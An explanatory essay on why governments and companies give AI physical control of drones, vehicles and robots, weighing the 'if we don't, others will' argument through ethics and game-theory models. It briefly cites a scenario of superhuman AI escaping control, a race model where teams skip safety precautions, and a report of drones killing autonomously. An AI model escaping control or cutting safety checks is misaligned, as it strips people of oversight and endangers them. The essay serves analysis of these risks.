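# Competitive pressure and the decision to give AI systems physical capabilities

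## What counts as giving AI physical capabilities, and who competes to do it?

An AI system has physical capabilities when it can change the physical world through a machine it directs, such as a drone, vehicle, robot or factory line. For most of its history, AI worked on text, images and records inside computers, and people had to act on its output. Now driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, AI steers explosive drones into Russian supply trucks, and a single AI model routes robots through Amazon's warehouses. One common reason governments and companies give for building such systems is that a rival will build them anyway. The strength of that reason depends on the machine and on whether a rival influenced the decision to build it.

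Chinese policy documents use the term "embodied AI" for AI built into a machine, such as a humanoid robot, that senses its surroundings and acts in them. The Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory prefers a wider category in *Physical AI* (2026), one that also includes systems without a single body. For example, it would include a traffic-control system that measures congestion, changes the signals and adjusts to the result.

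### Three degrees of physical capability

At the lowest degree of physical capability, AI advises people who then act. The American military's main targeting software, Maven Smart System, works this way. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the steps in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user picks one and orders the attack.

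People make the decisions, but far fewer people than before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 staff to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. On the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, the software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Mande and Allen think this speed doesn't reduce the quality of judgement, but they give no error rates. A staff one-hundredth the size can check as carefully only if the AI's labels seldom need correcting.

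At the middle degree, AI directs one machine within set limits. In a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, software steers and brakes. When the software cannot tell how to proceed, a remote worker offers guidance or approves a manoeuvre. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey, a critic of the industry, that these workers had never moved one of its taxis on an American road, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Markey's office put the same questions to seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla replied that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot measure how far a driverless car works alone.

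Many of Ukraine's small attack drones also belong at this degree. The pilot clicks on a target in the drone's camera feed, and the software tracks it and flies the last stretch even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. *AI drones in Ukraine*, in the Kyiv Independent, reports one manufacturer's preliminary claim that its module raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. The technique has spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones.

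At the highest degree, AI directs many machines with little supervision. The largest example is civilian. In 2025 Amazon put its millionth robot to work and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates robots across its warehouses without a person steering each one. Amazon expects the model to improve the robots' travel time by 10%. However, the robots move on floors that Amazon controls, and the model determines little beyond where and when each robot goes.

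Armed forces want something similar for drones, but today's swarms fall short of what the word suggests. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that in current swarms one operator controls many drones. The number can reach 100, but nobody has used the method on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer has had early versions in combat since April 2024. Its chief executive told the news agency AFP, in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, that people still decide what counts as a valid target.

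The number of machines and the freedom given to each are separate matters. A single drone that chooses whom to kill has more discretion than a million warehouse robots. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon, which means that, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that only finishes an attack its pilot chose is not an autonomous weapon. It is uncertain whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon against people. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their own communications in 2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim. CSIS (2026) judges that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", based partly on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted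 equipment.

### Why a machine differs from a chatbot for a competitor

A chatbot's mistake usually does physical harm only through what a person does next, but a car's mistake can injure a pedestrian directly. The Shanghai team notes that an engineer can restart a simulation from a saved state, but nobody can reset a spilled chemical or a broken part. The software therefore has to weigh whether it could recover from an action as well as whether the action will probably succeed. Releasing a vehicle too soon is also riskier for a company than releasing a chatbot too soon, because the company may be making repairs after a death rather than after complaints.

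Hardware also slows everyone down. A new chatbot can reach its users within hours, but a robot needs motors, batteries, sensors and a factory to assemble them. Some of the parts come from very few suppliers. *Embodied AI*, a study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, reports that one German and two Japanese firms make 90% of the ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A rival cannot close such a gap with a few weeks of programming, so a lead in manufacturing tends to last. It is also easier to see from outside than a lead in software. Autonomy can change faster because, as Mako points out, a software update can greatly expand what a machine already in service can do. Counting an adversary's drones therefore reveals little about how much they will do without a pilot next month.

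The strongest commercial reason to deploy robots quickly is to collect data. Developers trained chatbots on the huge amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable supply of data on physical tasks, such as what a hand feels when a glass begins to slip. Working robots can provide some of it. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes the deployment-data loop for a fleet of robots that share one model. The robots record what happens as they work, and developers use the pooled data to improve the model. They then send the improved model back to the robots, which gather broader experience.

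Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured one such loop in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*. They sent a wheeled robot with a camera on its arm into a Stanford library for two weeks to read the spines of Chinese, Japanese and Korean books. In each round, the robot used the latest version of the model, and a filter compared the model's readings with the library's catalogue and kept the close matches. The researchers then retrained the original model on all the matches collected so far to produce the version for the next round. After 2,103 shelves, the share of books the model identified correctly had risen from 32.0% to 71.8%. The model also got better at reading difficult text in general, improving from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. The robot saved the librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of work.

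That experiment relied heavily on the catalogue, which gave the researchers an answer key that nobody had to write. Few workplaces have one. In the main experiments of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of shared learning across 96 robots, human operators had to label each outcome and reset the scene. Companies that already run large fleets have an advantage. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics trained its models on the movements of hundreds of thousands of working robots, a record no newcomer could collect quickly.

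Some people in robotics doubt that the loop is worth much. The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that only a few tasks, driving above all, are valuable enough to justify collecting endless data from the same setting. Even in driving, Tesla's data from millions of miles was not enough by itself to produce a driverless taxi. The essay also notes that robots must reach a high success rate before anyone can deploy them, which suggests that much of the data they then record shows work they can already do. Companies can also get data without deploying robots. MERICS reports that one Chinese firm, AgiBot, builds special facilities where robots practise, while another, Galbot, relies mainly on simulation. The loop probably gives early deployers a real advantage in driving and warehouse work, but for general-purpose robots that advantage is still mostly a hope.

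### The competitors and what they hope to win

The United States and China compete for industrial and military strength. Beniamino Irdi, in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*, sees America ahead in language models and China ahead in the foundations for machines that act. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's, while China has the factories. Irdi expects a lasting advantage for whichever country first combines these strengths and deploys the result at scale. Sunny Cheung and Nathanael Cheng, writing in The Wire China, go further and treat the deployment-data loop as Beijing's strategy, in which local governments subsidise robots partly so that the machines will encounter complicated surroundings and improve. Cheung and Cheng want Washington to adopt a national robotics strategy, and their account of Chinese foresight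 supports their case for one. MERICS finds the same ambition in China but reports that the robots lack dexterity, cost too much and mostly perform limited tasks in trials.

States at war want to survive or win. Russia has roughly three soldiers for each of Ukraine's, and Ukrainian commanders hope that machines will make up the difference. Some Ukrainian developers also fear that Russia will achieve full autonomy first. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules for drones, compared full autonomy to the atomic bomb when he spoke to AFP for the Kyiv Post article, and asked his audience to imagine the Russians having it first.

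AI laboratories compete to supply software for machines built by others and for military commanders. Google DeepMind and the chip company Nvidia offer models for robots. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since signed agreements to provide theirs. Robot and vehicle makers are competing for a market that barely exists yet. The head of the Chinese robot company Unitree has called it "a trillion-yuan battlefield waiting to be claimed". Carmakers have entered this market because the batteries, cameras and sensors made for electric cars are also suitable for robots.

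The sides differ from one contest to another. Most of the big Chinese robot makers build on Nvidia's chips and software, so an American company profits from the Chinese side of the national rivalry. Ukrainian drone firms compete with Russia, but also with one another for buyers. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studies the war, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian drones is marketing, since a firm needs a selling point.

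### Reasons to deploy that have nothing to do with a rival

Labour shortage is the most widespread of these. China's workforce is shrinking and its wages are rising, so its factories would want robots even if no American company made them. The roboticist Ken Goldberg writes more generally in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that ageing populations do not have enough workers to support them.

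Lower costs, faster service or profit can be reason enough to give AI physical capabilities, even without a close competitor. Amazon, which describes itself as the world's largest operator of mobile robots, justified DeepFleet by cheaper and faster deliveries and named no rival. The library robot had no competitor, but it saved librarians' time and collected data that improved its own model, so gathering such data can be a reason to deploy even without competition. Competition adds the fear that starting later will mean a permanently worse product.

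Armed forces also want to keep soldiers safe, and they often cite this motive alongside rivalry. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, on its *Autonomous Warfare* page, promises both to replace troops in harm's way with machines and to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass". The deputy commander of Ukraine's forces told AFP that the main purpose of drone swarms was to save his soldiers' lives.

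Asking what would have happened if an actor had chosen differently helps separate the motives. If Russia had never put AI into a drone, Ukraine would still have wanted drones that fly the last stretch by themselves, because Russian jamming was cutting the link to the pilot. According to an analysis from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2026), a drone that guides itself needs no link that can be jammed. Ukraine therefore automated that step in response to Russian jamming, not to Russian AI. Azhnyuk's warning about who gets full autonomy first, by contrast, makes sense only if Russia is also trying to get it. An agreement by both sides to limit AI in drones would remove his reason for seeking full autonomy but would not stop the jamming.

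### Arms race, security dilemma and race to the bottom

In an arms race, two or more states increase the number or quality of their weapons in response to one another. Two countries that both buy drones because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race, since neither is responding to the other.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. This can produce an arms race between states that would all rather avoid one, because none of them can be sure what the others' weapons are for. Mako describes how this might happen with drones: if one country fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, even if they would prefer to keep a person in charge. The war in Ukraine is a poor example of a security dilemma, because Ukraine is responding to an invasion rather than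 misreading a neighbour's precautions. Countries that are rearming as they watch the war are better examples.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each actor lowers its safety standards because rivals gain by lowering theirs. Two robot companies could enter one, with no weapons or states involved, if each cut its testing to reach customers first, even though both would prefer that everyone tested properly. Chinese robot makers are already in a price war, which MERICS links to what Chinese commentators call "involution", a cycle of overproduction and vanishing profits. The price war would become a race to the bottom if firms began to save money on safety and more careful firms lost business as a result. Fierce competition alone doesn't show that this is happening, because low prices can ruin a company without making its robots more dangerous.

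## What does "if we do not, others will" claim, and does its conclusion follow?

People use the sentence "if we do not, others will" to argue either that stopping would change nothing or that it would change a great deal for the worse. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, made the first argument in July 2002, when he said that if his country stopped exporting arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* treats the remark as a typical excuse. The Trump administration used nearly the same words in 2019, after American lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But in Washington the phrase reflects the second argument. According to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023), officials there fear that customers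 will turn to America's adversaries and drift out of its sphere of influence.

Blair makes the no-difference version of the argument, that we may deploy or supply because someone else would if we refused, so our refusal changes nothing. The fear in Washington is close to the disadvantage version, that we must deploy because a rival who deploys alone would harm or beat us. Another example of the disadvantage version is the Ukrainian developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk's warning about Russian autonomy.

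### The four premises of the disadvantage version

Suppose officials argue that their government should field drones that choose their own targets because a rival will field them anyway. Their conclusion follows only if four premises are true.

The independence premise is that the rival will go ahead whatever the government does. If it is false, the government may create the danger it fears, because a rival that would have held back now deploys drones in response. To test the premise, a government can ask whether the rival began its drone programme before learning of the government's plans, and whether it has other reasons to want drones. The existence of the programme is not enough evidence, since the programme may be a response to the government's own plans. Russian jamming, for instance, gave Ukraine a reason to automate its drones that had nothing to do with Russian AI.

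If the rival does go ahead, officials must still show that the country is worse off when only the rival has the drones than when both sides have them. Without this disadvantage premise, the country loses nothing by waiting. The premise may be false, since a rival can spend heavily on a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles, and others can learn from its failure. Military exercises in which one side goes without the drones would test the premise. Results from battle would too, if they involve the same kind of drone. The success of Ukrainian drones that finish a pilot's attack is not evidence about drones that choose their own targets. The premise can also be true when both sides would be better off if neither had the drones, a situation game theorists have modelled in detail.

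Even if holding back would put a country at a real disadvantage, there may be a less dangerous remedy than deploying. The no-alternative premise is that no agreement, defence or law would protect the country as well as deploying would. If jammers and interceptors would protect it from a rival's drones as well as drones of its own would, the government does not need to field them. Officials could test the premise by comparing the cost and success of such defences with those of the drones, and by asking whether inspectors could detect a breach of an agreement. The premise is more plausible for autonomous weapons than for machines that satellites can count, because autonomy can be added through a software update, which is hard for inspectors to detect.

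The balance-of-risk premise is that the country's own deployment adds less danger than the loss it prevents. A drone that kills civilians, hits friendly troops or starts an unwanted battle could do more harm than the rival's advantage would have. The best evidence would be error rates in realistic conditions and a full record of accidents, but outsiders seldom see either. This is the only one of the four premises for which the organisations that want to deploy hold most of the evidence.

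All four are matters of degree, and an example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose the country would lose 10 if only the rival had the drones and 4 if both sides did, so having its own drones reduces the loss by 6. If the chance that the rival goes ahead is 0.9 whatever the country does, the expected reduction is 5.4. If accidents and strikes on wrong targets would cause a loss of 3, the government has a case for deploying, even without counting any gain from being the only side with drones. Now suppose a new defence cuts the loss when only the rival has drones from 10 to 7. The expected reduction falls to 2.7 and the case fails, although the rival is just as likely to go ahead. The case also fails without the defence if the chance that the rival goes ahead is 0.4, because the expected reduction is then 2.4.

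The conclusion also applies only to the kind of machine that the premises describe. For example, a rival's autonomous drones might justify fielding autonomous interceptors against them but give a country no reason to let a drone choose which people to kill.

### The no-difference version and why it conflicts with the other

The no-difference version does not require all four premises, only that a substitute would do the same thing, as soon and as harmfully. In 2014, after police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point". Hammond said that many countries made it and that the police "could buy CS gas from the US". In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen (2022) uses the case to examine what he calls the inconsequence argument, the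 no-difference version applied to arms sales.

The two versions are hard to reconcile, because our choice matters greatly in one and not at all in the other. A company that wants to sell targeting software to its own country's army might say that a competitor would sell the army the same software if the company refused, and also that the country would fall behind its enemies without the sale. If the first claim is true, the army will have the software either way and the country will not fall behind. The country would fall behind only if no competitor could take the company's place, and in that case the company is responsible for what its software does.

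An exporter can use both versions consistently by applying them to different losses. If a country refuses to sell tear gas to a foreign police force, the victims might suffer just as much from another country's tear gas, while the refusing country would lose money and influence. The money and influence are then the reason for the sale, and the no-difference version only answers an objection to it.

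### How much harm a refusal averts

Let the harm from our supplying be 1, p the chance that a substitute steps in if we refuse, and h the harm the substitute would do on the same scale. The expected harm after a refusal is p × h, so refusing averts 1 − p × h, which must be zero for the no-difference version to hold.

| Chance of a substitute (p) | Substitute's harm (h) | Expected harm after refusal | Effect of refusing |
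|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | averts 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | adds 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 | averts 0.28 |

Refusing leaves the expected harm unchanged only when p × h equals 1. A careful supplier whose likely substitute is more reckless has a stronger argument than Hammond's, because refusing may make matters worse. But even if the substitute would do a fifth more harm, refusing reduces the expected harm whenever the chance of a substitute is below about 0.83.

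The case for refusing is stronger if a substitute would take time to deliver. Suppose a weapon does its harm evenly over the ten years before defences against it arrive, and a substitute needs two years to deliver its own version. That version then does only eight-tenths of the harm it would have done without the delay. With p at 0.9 and h at 1.2, the expected harm after a refusal falls from 1.08 to about 0.86, so refusing averts about 0.14 instead of adding 0.08. This assumes that the defences arrive on the same date in either case. If nobody starts work on them until the weapon appears, refusing only postpones the harm. Substitutes are likely to take longer to deliver drones and robots than chatbots.

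The number of possible substitutes matters too. Suppose each other supplier has a 0.4 chance of refusing, independently of the rest. With one other supplier, p is 0.6. With four, the chance that at least one accepts is about 0.97, even though each is fairly reluctant. Hammond could name many sources of tear gas, but only a few companies make the most capable AI models.

Our choice can also change p. If a public refusal raised each of the four suppliers' chance of refusing from 0.4 to 0.8, p would fall from 0.97 to 0.59. With h at 1, refusing would then avert 0.41 of the harm instead of 0.03. Hammond named the United States as the substitute, an ally that Britain could have asked to refuse as well. A refusal can also raise p if it draws attention to a profitable contract and attracts new bidders.

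The formula assumes that a substitute acts only if we refuse, as when a laboratory has a single vacancy. But two armies can both field drones. If the rival will field its drones whatever we do, ours add to the harm, and holding back prevents all the harm ours would have caused. The premise that the rival will act regardless therefore undermines the claim that our refusal makes no difference. A government that accepts this premise still has to show that its own drones would prevent a greater loss than they cause.

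### Doing harm that would happen anyway

The best-known example of a person in this position is in Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without George's scruples who is likely to pursue the research more zealously. In the formula, p is close to 1 and h is above 1, so refusing adds harm.

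Williams concludes that taking the job would still be wrong. He argues against what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under that doctrine, George must treat the other man's research as if it were his own, so a stranger's plans determine what George does with his life. Williams thinks each person is specially responsible for his own actions. He argues that it attacks George's integrity to demand that he abandon a deep commitment because someone else's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences.

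A related objection is that taking part in a wrong makes a person complicit, even if the wrong would happen anyway. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says, for example, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that it is wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman does. But the victim's prospects do matter in some cases. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim probably should. Christensen compares this with a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldiers plan to kill only one person and will give Jim some jelly beans for doing it instead. Tadros thinks Jim would surely act wrongly, even though the victim would be no worse off than if Jim refused. Someone who accepts both verdicts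 thinks that "he would have died anyway" can excuse a killing that saves other people but not one that merely profits the killer.

Unlike Jim, arms exporters usually foresee harm without intending it. Christensen points out that an exporter's plan succeeds once the customer has bought the weapons, even if rebels destroy them on arrival. He suggests that the sale may still be exploitation, because the exporter profits by making it easier to inflict misfortune on other people. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by easing it.

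His main argument is that people under an oppressive government may reasonably see a foreign arms sale as a sign that the seller does not care what happens to them, and that this insult harms them further. This gives even someone who judges actions only by their consequences a reason to object to the sale. The argument applies only if the victims find out about the sale, and for most of them the insult must matter less than the weapon itself.

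The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, gives the opposing answer. He considers Britain's sale of arms to South Africa under apartheid and a scientist's work on chemical weapons. He calls the idea that evil may come into the world, but not through me, the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian writer who urged people to take no part in lies. Glover objects that those who follow the principle keep their own hands clean, but other people will probably suffer as a result. He adds that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the refusal a mistake.

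Glover sees several reasons for the scientist to refuse the job. The scientist could look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not bother to do. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in order to work slowly would require constant deception, which could become a habit in the rest of the scientist's life. But Glover admits that these side effects may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. In such a case he accepts the no-difference version.

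Williams's argument is easier to apply to an engineer than to a defence ministry, because a ministry has not built a life around a commitment and has a duty to protect the citizens its refusal might harm. Glover's argument is the better guide for a ministry, but only where the estimates of p and h are reliable.

Some philosophers have gone further than Glover and recommended certain harmful jobs. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) argues that people should measure their effect against that of whoever would replace them. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and a replacement would save nine, the worker saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, someone may do more good in a well-paid job in a controversial industry, such as arms manufacturing, than in a harmless job, if they do no more harm than a replacement would and give the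 extra money to charity. MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George, but says it does not extend to people who lack George's commitments.

MacAskill supports his view with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. This defence depends on doing good that the replacement would not have done, so a company that supplies a weapon and keeps the profit cannot use it. MacAskill later became more cautious. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) concludes that choosing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

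### What a supplier would have to know

Most suppliers who use the no-difference version are guessing at p and h. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* describes the belief that customers will turn to America's competitors as "a fundamental assumption" of the country's arms sales policy. Christensen would instead have officials presume that a sale makes a difference until they have evidence that it does not, because buyers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality. In his view, an official who approves a sale without checking acts wrongly, even if it later turns out that another country would have sold the same weapons.

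To show that approving a sale makes no difference, officials would have to know how much the other suppliers could deliver, when and at what price, and whether those suppliers' governments might refuse a licence. Price matters because a cheap offer leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. In July 2015, less than a year after the police used tear gas on the protesters, Britain licensed one firm to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. Christensen observes that a government cannot know its approval makes no difference if it does not know how much it has approved.

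80,000 Hours changed its advice for similar reasons. It had once suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically close to zero, because someone else would do the job, and had partly defended harmful careers on that basis. In 2015 it apologised for oversimplifying. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody, or somebody noticeably worse. Even if a replacement would do half as much harm, taking a very harmful job still adds "a lot of harm".

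The substitute also gives up other work. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the iteration effect: the replacement leaves a job, someone else leaves another job to fill it, and so on. If a rival company moved its best engineers onto a drone contract, its warehouse robots might arrive later, and the harm or benefit of that delay should be counted too.

When the harm is large, small errors in these estimates matter. Suppose a weapon would kill 10,000 people, and there is a 99% chance that another supplier would provide an equally harmful one if the first refused. Refusing averts only 1% of the expected harm, but that is 100 deaths. Glover says people dismiss such a contribution as negligible because of an illusion of scale, when saving even one life matters however many others are lost. But if the substitute would do just 2% more harm than the original,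 refusing adds about 98 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate an unknown competitor's conduct to within 2%. So when a substitute is almost certain, the calculation may not even show whether refusing does good or harm, and questions of complicity and influence become more important.

### If everyone reasons the same way

A common reply to the no-difference version is to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. If every chemist takes the job because another would, the laboratory always has staff, but it would close if they all refused.

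Glover thinks the question achieves little. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that it has to include everything relevant about the situation, so it becomes "What if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take it?" Nothing would change, which is what the original chemist said. Leaving out what other people will do can be disastrous. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be safer if every state did, and then be the only one to disarm. The point also supports the disadvantage version, since a government cannot protect its citizens by acting as if its rivals had already agreed to hold back.

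Glover takes a different view of small harms that add up. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, the bandits return a week later and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the village is just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. The same principle applies to the companies that make a drone's motors, cameras and chips. A company can't escape responsibility on the grounds that its part makes no noticeable difference to the number of people the drones kill. It would have to show that another company would have supplied the part.

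A group can do great harm even if each of its members is replaceable. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog criticising MacAskill's argument quotes a Wall Street veteran who was asked how much participants in the mortgage securities business would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused. He answered, "More than they have ever made." The no-difference version is therefore weaker for a government that regulates a whole industry than for one company within it. The company can point to competitors that would replace it, but the government can restrain them all at once, leaving only suppliers abroad to take their place.

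Glover concedes that the results would be bad if people generally reasoned as he does, because most would bend the argument to suit themselves. He concludes that someone who rightly accepts the no-difference version should sometimes keep quiet about it. Ministers and companies go against this advice when they use the argument to win public support.

### A prediction that makes itself true

One side effect Glover discusses is the spiral, in which the number of people who act in a certain way leads others to join them. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, and confidence falls further. Rivalry can work similarly. Suppose two governments each field autonomous drones because they believe the other probably will. Each can then point to the other's drones as proof that it was right. Yet if both had expected restraint, both might have held back. The independence premise, that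 the rival would deploy regardless of what we did, was therefore false even though the prediction that it would deploy came true.

The fact that both sides deployed therefore doesn't show whether either would have done so alone. Public warnings may make the problem worse, because officials who announce that a rival is certain to build a weapon also give that rival reason to expect that their own side will build it.

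How far one refusal can interrupt such a spiral depends on who refuses. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his essay, Williams doubts that George's example would influence anyone, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover agrees about obscure scientists but thinks a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. He writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Governments and leading AI companies are more like Russell than George in this respect. When Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, for instance, its competitors and customers could see it.

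The objection does not show that one government should hold back alone. Someone who keeps a falling currency while everyone else sells it loses money even if the panic began with a false rumour. Similarly, a government may be sure that its rival is acting out of needless fear and still have to face the rival's drones. It can, however, try to change both sides' expectations together, for example through an agreement that each side can check. Until it has seriously tried this, it has little basis for the premise that it has no alternative.

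Some rivals, moreover, would go ahead whatever they expected of others, as Chinese factories short of workers probably would with robots.

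## When does rivalry lead actors to deploy sooner than they think safe?

Two governments can both field autonomous drones even though each would prefer that neither did. Game theorists explain this with simple games in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both deploy, and 0 if it alone holds back. Their choices then depend on the payoff from deploying alone.

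| Our payoff | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We deploy | 5 (prisoner's dilemma) or 3 (stag hunt) | 2 |

If a government that deploys alone gets 5, each government does better by deploying. It gets 5 rather than 4 if its rival waits, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival deploys. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both deploy and get 2 when both could have had 4 by waiting.

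Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both deploy, while a government that deploys alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by matching the other. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, holding back pays 4q on average and deploying pays 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 2/3. A government that puts q at 60% will deploy, even though it would rather both held back than deploy alone.

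### Enforcement and assurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, promises achieve little, because each government gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own. The governments need enforcement, such as sanctions on whoever deploys first. A penalty that cut a lone deployer's payoff from 5 to 3 would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which the governments would still need a reason to trust each other.

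In the stag hunt, neither government wants to deploy if the other holds back. To keep the other from deploying, each only has to show that it is holding back itself, for instance by admitting inspectors.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that defecting always pays in AI governance, and cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But in a stag hunt, where defecting pays only if the other side defects, two sides that expected each other to defect would have escalated in the same way.

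In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) lists what makes cooperation more likely in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side is more likely to hold back if mutual restraint brings greater benefits, deploying alone brings smaller ones, mutual deployment does more harm, or it expects the other side to hold back. But Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which here means holding back while the other side deploys, drives the security dilemma most strongly. Suppose jammers and interceptors raised the payoff from holding back alone in the stag hunt from 0 to 1. A government would then hold back if it thought the probability q that its rival would hold back was above 1/2, instead of 2/3.

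A state that can survive a rival's cheating has time to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could take a relaxed view of minor wars on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The security dilemma is also milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. That difference is hard to see in drones whose purpose can change with a software update.

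*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, applies similar conditions to AI companies. It lists five that make companies more likely to cooperate: high trust, a shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, little to gain from cheating, and a shared loss if everyone cheats.

Officials can also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

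### When the technology itself is dangerous

The danger of a technology can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes two sides that could each build an AI far more capable than people, which might escape control and ruin both. If winning is worth 1, losing −1, a mutual pause 0 and the disaster −9, building alone beats a mutual pause only when the chance of disaster is below 10%. At 10%, the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). Above 10%, each side prefers to pause if the other will. If the disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%.

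The essay concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible in theory above the threshold, but it may still require a great deal of trust. With the same payoffs and an 11% chance of disaster, each side would have to be about 90% sure that the other would pause. At a 20% chance of disaster, being 44% sure would be enough.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar shift in a model of the United States and China written for the think tank RAND. In the basic version, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two countries sabotage each other. Adding shared risks of catastrophe to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

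A faulty drone or robot can't do harm on that scale, but the decision to deploy still depends on how much a smaller accident would hurt the actor that deploys, relative to what it hopes to win. Harm to bystanders affects that decision only if the actor cares about them or the law makes it pay for the harm.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers can also skip some safety precautions but not others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each chooses how careful to be.

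Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

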